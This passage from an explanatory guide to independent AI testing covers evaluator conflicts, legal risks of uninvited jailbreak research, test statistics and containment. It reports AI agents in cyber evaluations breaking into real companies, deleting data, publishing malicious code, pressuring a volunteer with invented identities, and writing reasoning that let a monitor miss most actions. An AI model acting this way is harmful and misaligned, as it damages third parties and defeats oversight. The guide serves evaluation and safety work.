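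Goodfire illustrates another kind of conflict. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of a sale could give an evaluator a reason to please the buyer, though Goodfire's refusal is also evidence of independence. The arrangement looks more like consulting than auditing, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving the models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. OpenAI may benefit a great deal from this work, but the public should not count it as a fourth independent check.

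Individual testers can also have conflicts of interest. AI evaluation is a small field, and people move between developers and evaluators, as METR's founder did when she left OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company may soften a report. OpenAI's rules therefore include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are required waits between two roles when moving directly from one to the other might compromise someone's judgment. These periods work best when they are long enough to make doing the company a favor pointless. But a long wait could also deter the best candidates from becoming evaluators, in a field that already has few qualified people.

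### Evidence for pooled funding

Under pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund and an independent body would use it to hire evaluators. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a version of this in a field experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Certain factories there had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers left this system in place for about half of them.

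For the other factories, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter. The repeated measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they inspected then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between factories. The heaviest polluters made the largest reductions.

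The experiment is strong evidence that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they inspect can produce misleading reports, and that better arrangements can change both the reports and the companies' behavior. It does not show that payment from a common fund would have been enough alone, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and repeated measurements, and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. A proposal that adopts the common fund but lets each AI company choose its evaluator would leave out random assignment, an important part of what they tested.

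The Gujarat audits also differed from AI testing in that they were mandatory, and a regulator could penalize factories that broke the limits. Auditors measured known pollutants against a numerical standard, and someone else could repeat the measurement with the same equipment. Evaluators have no comparable instrument for determining whether a model is deceptive, so two honest teams could reach different conclusions. The lack of such an instrument would also make it difficult to pay evaluators for accuracy.

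Random assignment would be harder as well. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could inspect any of them, while AI has a few leading developers and a small number of evaluators with different specialties. A fund could not sensibly send biosecurity experts to examine training code, but it could choose at random among the organizations qualified for a particular task if the companies agreed to admit whichever one it picked. Repeating a sample of the work seems easier to apply to AI. A second team could reanalyze some of the transcripts behind an evaluator's main findings without repeating the whole assessment, but it would need the same access to the company's records as the first team.

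## Getting legal permission to test without an invitation

People who test an AI system without an invitation still accept the developer's terms of service when they open an account, and those terms often forbid the prompts that a test requires. The developer can close the account or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, it can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Breaking either law can also be a crime. Producing certain outputs, especially sexual images of children, can itself be a crime.

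### Account bans and their effect on research

AI researchers have the most direct experience with account bans. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had helped document what he and Gary Marcus called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for that work without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

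Researchers whose accounts were suspended often had no clear way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues examined seven developers and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other projects that depend on the same model.

The paper's evidence that this deters research comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Others chose milder attacks, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own machines without risking an account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Longpre added that researchers may fear losing job opportunities at these companies.

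These discussions cannot show how much research was lost because, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, they heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research, not from those who gave up. They were also arguing for a reform that would benefit them. Still, their account is plausible. They cite a 2023 Ars Technica report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because they feared a lawsuit. The reprisals they describe against AI researchers are suspensions, while their examples of legal threats come mostly from computer security and social media.

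### Whether a prompt can be a computer crime

The CFAA prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license plate database for money had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. By the same reasoning, customers who ask a chatbot a forbidden question are using a service that is open to them.

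A jailbreak is harder to classify because it defeats a safeguard, which a court might regard as a technical barrier. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI said the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with prompts to obtain its evidence.

A tester who opens a second account after being banned may face more legal risk than before the ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing to use the site after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission can.

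The US Department of Justice reduced the risk of prosecution in May 2022, when it directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". Researchers must also try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. This definition can cover testing whether a chatbot leaks customer records, but not studying whether it gives women worse career advice than men, because that bias is not a security flaw.

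However, the department also ruled out charges based only on a breach of terms of service. It gave the example of creating fictional accounts on a hiring or housing website. This rule should protect most studies of bias or harmful advice, because the testers use their own accounts. The narrow definition matters more to researchers who get past a technical barrier to study something other than security, for instance by breaking into a content filter's settings to check whether it treats dialects unequally.

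The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. According to Krebs on Security, legal experts warned researchers that they could not use it as a defense in court. The policy also does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a company can still sue someone the government would not prosecute.

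### The refused copyright exemption

Section 1201 could apply if a tester bypasses a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted software or other works. A violation is a crime if it is willful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A paid consultant is more likely to meet that condition than an academic. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

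In the rulemaking round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a DMCA exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including their biases. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, supported an exemption similar to the existing one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter recommended refusing the researchers' request, and the Librarian of Congress agreed.

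Perlmutter considered the research important but thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes her view that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a statement about the policy behind the proposed research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

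The refusal therefore does not mean that testing AI breaks copyright law. Perlmutter's reasoning suggests that section 1201 is not the main obstacle for many tests, since no copyright exemption can reopen a suspended account. But if a company brings a claim over a jailbreak, the tester has no AI exemption to rely on. Under the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), the current exemptions last three years from October 28, 2024. The Copyright Office began the round that produced them in June 2023, so on the same timetable it would call for new petitions in mid-2026 and announce the results in October 2027.

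### When the output itself is illegal

A company that promises not to sue testers still cannot authorize them to commit a crime. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for certain content can be illegal in some jurisdictions, even as a test. They recommend that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create legal protection for responsible testing.

Britain has done this for sexual images of children. British law already makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute such images, including those made with AI. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any computer-made image that "appears to be a photograph", and a 2009 act covers certain other images, such as drawings, so a tester cannot avoid the law by asking a model for a cartoon. The lawyer Daniel Jackson notes in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that AI images increasingly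 fall between the two categories, which can make it unclear which offense applies.

These laws also stopped developers from checking their own models. In November 2025, Home Office minister David Hanson proposed a "technology testing defence" in the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. DIGIT reported that child safety charities and technology companies could become "authorised testers" and examine models before release.

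The defense became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which also creates an offense of possessing an AI model made or adapted to produce these images. According to the UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Secretary of State can permit "relevant organisations" to possess such a model for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what it can do. The law received royal assent on April 29, 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on June 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The new offense was not yet in force in August.

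An uninvited individual gains little from this, because the government has to authorize the tester. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also includes a defense to the new offense for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but defendants have to prove that this was their purpose. It would be reckless to plan a test around a defense that the tester can raise only after being charged. Someone who suspects that a model can produce illegal images should report the suspicion to an authorized organization without trying to confirm it.

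### Separate protection against lawsuits and bans

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The company treats their work as authorized under the CFAA, makes no claim under the DMCA and waives any conflicting terms of service. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid harming users. If they come across someone else's private data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

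The second promise, a technical safe harbor, protects the researcher's account. It is necessary because a company can keep its promise not to sue while its automated systems suspend the same researcher for sending suspicious prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to provide it:

- Approval in advance: Universities, nonprofits or a public body vet researchers and give them access through keys that the developer can trace. The vetting organization is responsible for any misuse of its keys. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary in a similar arrangement for social media data.
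- Appeal afterwards: The company may suspend an account, but it must explain its decision, offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone who was doing good-faith research.

Longpre and colleagues argue that malicious users could not exploit a legal safe harbor just by calling themselves researchers, because protection depends on their conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak for fraud, or never reported it, would not meet the conditions and could still be sued. This argument works well for lawsuits, since the company loses nothing by waiting for the evidence before it sues.

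The answer is weaker for account bans, because a company has to decide whether to block someone before it knows what they will do. A user who obtains working instructions for a weapon still has them after reporting the jailbreak exactly as the rules require. For material this dangerous, approval in advance is safer, and a company could reasonably require it. In tests for bias or bad medical advice, a user who is wrongly allowed to continue can do much less damage, so a chance to appeal the ban would usually be enough.

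Each method has a weakness. A company could approve only a few friendly universities, a risk Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. An appeal can take weeks, during which the researcher cannot finish the test and the developer may change the model.

### HackerOne's framework, clause by clause

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne, the platform that handled the curl report, introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that its customers can adopt for AI testing. The table lists the statement's terms.

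| Clause | What the company promises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | To protect research on AI systems it owns or controls | It cannot authorize tests of anyone else's system |
| Timing | To protect research reported while its program is active | The position before a report, or after the program ends, is unclear |
| Purpose | To accept tests for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" | Testers must try to avoid harm and use the results mainly for safety or security |
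| Terms of service | To waive terms that would interfere with the research | Only "on a limited basis" |
| Legal action | Not to sue or report testers, even if they bypass technical protections | Other companies and prosecutors have made no such promise |
| Claims by others | To make known that the tester acted in good faith | Only if the tester asks and the company has the information |
| Bad faith | No protection | Examples include withholding findings until paid, needless damage, taking sensitive data and copying a system to build a competing product |
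| Doubtful cases | None, but testers should ask first | No deadline for an answer |

The most important improvement is the wording about the research's purpose, because "unintended outcome" covers biased answers and harmful advice, which the Justice Department's definition leaves out. The company also declares the research authorized, which should somewhat reduce the risk of prosecution, since a CFAA charge depends on a lack of authorization.

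The statement does not mention account suspensions, so it does not commit a company to keeping a tester's account open or hearing an appeal. A tester could still argue that a company that has waived its terms has no grounds for a ban. HackerOne's framework provides much of the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but not their technical safe harbor.

The statement also does not specify who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. HackerOne's separate guidance, *Safe Harbor*, recommends that the company not decide this alone and never withdraw protection retroactively. These principles would be more useful in the statement itself, because a tester in a dispute will want to hold the company to its own words.

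Customers also have to opt in to the AI statement, while HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs. Adopting the statement does not extend a program's scope, the list of systems it covers, so a company could display the AI safe harbor badge while listing only its website and not its chatbot.

### What large developers promise

Developers' policies tend to be narrower than HackerOne's statement because most began as rules for security research. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same definition as the Justice Department, so its policy protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability". They must also design their tests to avoid harm to IBM. That presumably means damage to its systems, but researchers might worry that it includes bad publicity.

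GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes the coding assistant Copilot, promises not to take civil or criminal action against researchers who break its rules accidentally or in good faith. It considers security research that follows its policy to be authorized under the CFAA and the DMCA. It also promises not to give a researcher's name to a third party without written permission, a promise that HackerOne's statement does not include. But these protections are again about security, so they are much more useful to someone who makes Copilot reveal private code than to someone who studies whether its suggestions are biased.

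OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". In 2024, after seeing an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, the company expanded its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. For example, an independent researcher may not know whether their work counts as academic.

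In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. This clause takes away much of a safe harbor's value, because researchers need protection most when the company is angry about what they found. HackerOne now advises companies against such clauses.

### One researcher and one planned test

Suppose Ana, an independent researcher in the United States, wants to know whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. She plans to open an account as a 15-year-old, send 300 prompts and try jailbreaks whenever the chatbot refuses. She also wants to repeat the test in a fitness app another company built on the same model. She may also test whether the chatbot's image tool would sexualize the fictional teenager. The developer has adopted HackerOne's AI statement and lists the chatbot in its program.

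| Step | What protects her | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a teenager | The developer's waiver of its terms; the Justice Department's rule on terms of service | The developer can still suspend her account |
| Using jailbreaks | The developer's promise not to sue over bypassed protections | The federal policy on security research, because bad dieting advice is not a security flaw |
| Testing the fitness app | The Justice Department's rule on terms of service, if she uses her own account | The developer's promise, because another company runs the app and can sue her |
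| Seeing another customer's chat by accident | Stopping at once and reporting it | Nothing is likely to protect her if she goes on to collect more chats |
| Requesting sexual images of the teenager | Nothing | No company can authorize a crime |

Ana should drop the last step and ask the app's maker for permission before she tests the app. She can also describe the main test to the developer in advance and ask it not to suspend her account. This makes a misunderstanding less likely, but the developer could then watch her account or change the chatbot before she finishes. If she prefers not to give notice, she should at least use an account she doesn't need for other work, and save every prompt and answer as she goes in case she loses access.

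If the developer instead had a policy like IBM's, she would have no clear protection for the dieting prompts or the jailbreaks, even though they are the purpose of her test. The policy would be more likely to protect her if she tested whether the chatbot leaks other customers' conversations, since such a leak is a security flaw.

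## Designing the test and keeping it contained

Ana suspects that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice, and she has to turn that suspicion into a claim she can test. "Dangerous advice" is too vague, because she could decide which answers count after reading them. A better claim specifies the user, the request and the failure. For example, when a user who says she is 15 asks how to lose weight fast, the chatbot recommends eating fewer than a set number of calories a day. Ana can take the limit from medical guidance, and she should write it down before she sends the first prompt.

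The tester then keeps the model version and settings constant as far as she can. Consumer chatbots don't show which dated model they use, so she records the time of every conversation and her account settings. She also starts a new chat for each prompt and turns off any memory of earlier ones. She sends the same few prompts at the beginning and end of the test as a rough check on whether the developer changed something in between. If she uses the API instead, she can request a dated version and keep the temperature and system prompt constant.

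Ana's choice of prompts depends on whom her claim is about. To estimate how often teenagers run into the flaw, she needs questions like theirs. To learn whether a determined user can get the advice, she needs jailbreaks, and her success rate will depend on her skill as well as the chatbot. She could use 200 of her 300 prompts for ordinary questions and 100 for jailbreaks, and report the two results separately. Asking some of the ordinary questions again as an adult would show whether the chatbot takes the user's age into account.

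### How many runs a test needs

The formula given earlier for the chance that n runs all miss a flaw with rate p, (1 − p)^n, also shows how many runs a test needs. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw at least once, the chance of missing it must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a flaw that appears in 2 percent of runs, the result is 148.3, so Ana needs 149 runs.

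| Share of runs with the flaw | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Ana's 200 ordinary questions would probably reveal a 2 percent flaw but would miss a 0.1 percent flaw about four times out of five.

Ana can tell little about how common a flaw is from seeing it once. To estimate its rate, she needs a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with her count. Suppose 12 of the 200 answers fail, which is 6 percent. If the true rate were 3.5 percent, she would expect 7 failures, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √(200 × 0.035 × 0.965), or about 2.6, so 12 would be almost two standard deviations above the expected count. If the true rate were 10 percent, she would expect 20 failures with a standard deviation of 4.2, and 12 would be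 almost two standard deviations below. Rates much outside these limits would make her result surprising, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 3.5 to 10 percent.

This is Wilson's method, which works better for rare failures than putting a fixed margin on either side of 6 percent. If testers used it on many tests, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs. With 48 failures in 800 runs, the interval would still stretch from 4.6 to 7.9 percent.

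The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If Ana instead sends 40 questions five times each, her 200 runs cover only 40 questions. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ measures how similar the results for one question are, from 0 to 1. With five repeats and a ρ of 0.5, her 200 runs give about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 2 to 14 percent.

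Runs can also influence one another when the system under test is an agent, a model that carries out many steps with software tools. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The institute counted misconduct in 10 of the 122 runs, but a confidence interval calculated from that figure would be unsound if it treated the runs as independent.

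Intervals are especially useful for comparing models. In September 2026, Anthropic published how often its models took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system, during a simulated hacking exercise. The rates were 82 percent of runs for Claude Mythos 5, 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31 percent for Claude Opus 5. If each figure comes from 150 independent runs, as the description suggests, the intervals are about 75 to 87 percent for Mythos 5, 26 to 41 for Mythos 5.1 and 24 to 39 for Opus 5. Mythos 5 was clearly worse, but the other two intervals overlap too much to rank those models. Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high because another model improvised the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behavior.

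A noisy test can also hide a real difference. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic compared two versions of the model. One had trained on exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that it can't complete a task. The version trained without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs. Employees also found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehavior. More runs might have shown whether the gap was real.

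### Grading answers and keeping records

Grading errors change both the measured rate and the number of runs a test needs. Suppose 2 percent of answers are dangerous, and the grader catches 80 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The grader will flag about 2.6 percent of all answers (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01), and more than a third of those flags will be false. If the grader instead catches only half of the dangerous answers, it correctly flags only 1 percent of all answers, and Ana needs 299 runs to have the same chance of finding the flaw.

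She can ask two people to grade the answers separately, using written rules and without knowing which age she gave. In a large test, a language model usually does the grading, and people should check a random sample of its decisions. The sample has to include answers the model passed, because checking only flagged answers reveals false alarms but not misses.

Anyone who wants to repeat the test needs the exact prompts in order, the complete answers, the times, the model name and settings, and the grading rules. Ana should also keep the runs she excluded and record why, so that others can check whether she dropped inconvenient results. For an agent, the record should cover its tools, network configuration and actions. The agent's own explanation is not enough. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the transcript of an attack by Mythos 5, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the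 model's actions because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

If Ana finds no failures, the chatbot may be safe, or she may not have tried hard enough to bring the behavior out. Large developers have the same problem. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misbehavior as severe as its models later showed in hacking tests. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted limits. The runs that went wrong lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a much shorter test might have ended before the misbehavior appeared.

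Commercial testers have little time to search for such conditions. Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, tests models for several leading developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations. Irregular found that models attacked real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. By the table above, a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a good chance of seeing one event that rare.

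A reassuring result from a single run can also be luck. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, identified the target as real and stopped. Anthropic cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism. Its researchers later restarted the model from various points in the same transcript, and in most of the new runs it continued the attack. Google has said that its Gemini model stopped on its own in all three of its incidents. Even if those runs were independent, a model that stops only 37 percent of the time would stop in all three about one time in 20.

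Models may also recognize a test and behave differently. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. Reading a model's reasoning only partly solves this. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR doubted that the company's evidence about hidden reasoning on complex tasks applied to simple thoughts, such as noticing a test. A model might therefore recognize a test without writing that down.

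Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, so testers cannot assume that recognition always makes a model look safer than it is. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every run with a severely harmful action involved a model that considered some part of the situation fake. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. Because everything in the exercise was in fact simulated, the result may exaggerate the danger to real people.

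Evaluators are cautious about how well results carry over to real use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers cannot yet evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that agents and groups of agents add more variation. "It's a mess," she said. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said it was hard to tell at any given time whether evaluations were sufficient, though he still counts them among the industry's best evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results generalize far, but he sees strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to serve long-term goals of their own. These doubts apply most to broad claims of safety. If Ana can reproduce a failure in her test, the failure is real even if her failure rate is a poor predictor of what other users will see.

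### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, models from four developers left Irregular's simulations and entered real organizations' systems. The simulations were meant to test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, often by having it break into a fictional company's network to retrieve hidden data. Anthropic and OpenAI had their models tested without the usual protections against hacking.

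Irregular's environments had internet access that the developers did not know about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, which Irregular missed when it checked the name. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the models had reason to think the real systems were part of the exercise.

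Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organizations. In four of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to the later assessment, the model also deleted records. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get into the company's database. The sixth run involved the research model that eventually stopped.

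In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. Anthropic then searched far more transcripts and found no other case as serious.

| Developer | Systems entered | How the developer learned of it | First public account |
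|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Those of three organizations, plus outside systems in the January case | Its own reviews, on July 24 and in August | July 30; the January case in September |
| OpenAI | One real website | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | One outside service | Irregular told it | Early August |
| Google | Those of three companies, in May | Irregular told all affected developers in late July | September 18 |

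OpenAI (2026) describes a model that exploited a basic weakness in the website and then used credentials it found to operate the site. Griffin and Metz identify Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Gemini guessed a password in one run and used credentials from public repositories in two others, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July. That was about two months after Gemini's break-ins.

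Irregular says the public accounts concern one underlying issue in a single scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". A critic named Woodward, quoted by The Record, objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. Anthropic's account supports him, since its first three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. The distinction matters for the repair because changing the company's name would have fixed only one scenario, while the open connection could cause trouble in any of them.

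Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

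AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave the agents in its exercises internet access so that they could download tools and work like real attackers. Between July 25 and 28, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

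### Isolating the test

Ana's dieting test needs little containment, because the chatbot only returns text to her. A tester has more duties when a system can run code, send messages or spend money, because a mistake can then affect people who never agreed to take part.

The safest default is an isolated environment with no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets this rule for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced protections against hacking. The environment may connect only to the model itself, and the tester must keep the access keys outside it and verify the settings before each evaluation. Before the evaluation, testers should let the model look for ways out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second isolated environment. By August 31, Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations under these rules.

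Isolation makes some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet and that a test without it can underestimate what a model would enable them to do. That is a reasonable argument for some access, but access doesn't have to mean an open connection. If agents only need to download tools, a tester can place copies inside the environment. AISI now plans finer controls on its hacking exercises and will require a justification each time it grants internet access. For tests that do need the internet, Anthropic wants to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its permitted scope.

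Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had received impossible tasks by mistake. AISI points out that this explains only part of the behavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. But checking for a solution takes little effort and removes one reason for a model to look outside the test. Before each run, testers should also check again that the fictional names in the task don't match real websites, because someone may have registered one.

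Instructions can reinforce the technical barriers. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the model finds that it has access, whereas the old wording would then be false and give the model a reason to dismiss real systems as fake. A list of permitted targets is not enough on its own. AISI had named the networks its agents could attack but had not told them how they could use the internet.

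### Stopping the test and notifying people

A stop procedure defines what ends a run and who can end it. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of a security alert on July 28, but the misconduct had begun on July 25. The alert came from a general security system that detected unusual traffic, and nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before the model can carry it out, ends the task, and alerts a person.

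Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards is likely to miss rare breaches. If Anthropic had checked a random 1 percent of the 141,006 runs, it would have had only about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six that reached real systems. Automated monitoring is also difficult because, as Irregular notes, a hacking test consists largely of suspicious actions. One practical rule is to end the run whenever the model connects to an address outside the approved list, whatever reason it gives. The model should also be able to stop and report that it cannot finish, an option that the January incident suggests was missing.

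Once the test has stopped, the tester should first notify the people whose systems it reached, because they may need to change passwords or remove malicious code. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27, although it could not immediately reach one of the organizations. The other two had not noticed the break-ins and learned of them only from Anthropic. A tester can save time by agreeing in advance who will contact the affected parties and by preparing a short message with the times, addresses and accounts involved.

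The tester should then tell the developer and anyone else who uses the same test environment. Irregular informed OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, which allowed OpenAI to investigate its own runs. AISI told OpenAI on August 3, six days after discovering the misconduct. Before publishing, it also notified GitHub, the platform on which the agents had approached the software project, and they removed what the agents had left behind. Google says it made sure that the three companies Gemini hacked knew about the break-ins. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google did not consider public disclosure necessary because the break-ins had caused no harm. Companies need to know about a break-in even if it damaged nothing, because the intruder may have exposed a password.

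### Protecting borrowed access

Attackers can also reach a developer's models through testers, as in the theft of METR's key mentioned earlier. In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a login. An error in the application, which the researcher had written largely with AI, silently disabled the login and left the server open for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its API key and received it, then used the key for three weeks to run publicly available models, consuming about $600,000 in credits (METR, 2026).

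METR overlooked the theft partly because its own evaluations use so many credits. The developer had provided the credits for free, so METR didn't receive the bills that would have alerted an ordinary customer. It also couldn't set a spending limit on the key. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and requires a security review before researchers put applications online.

METR learned of a second problem in May, while attackers were searching its public systems for weaknesses. A public tool for reading test transcripts had a bug that could expose unpublished results, and METR had mistakenly stored some data from sensitive models in the same database. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it privately, and METR took the tool offline and paid a bounty. The attackers had also probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained private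 data.

METR now runs its public applications separately from its internal systems, so that an error in one should not expose the other. It has also hired a head of security and expanded its work with an outside security firm. An individual or small nonprofit may not be able to afford these measures, but short-lived keys and a record of who holds each one cost little. Ana needs only an ordinary account. If a developer offered her a version without safeguards, she should accept it only if she is sure she could keep it from other people.

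## Writing the report and getting it to those who can act

After a test, the tester has prompts, answers and a failure rate. The person who opens the report at the company did not see the test, and may have only a few minutes to decide whether the problem is genuine, how serious it is and which team should deal with it. The report has to make those decisions easy.

### A sample report

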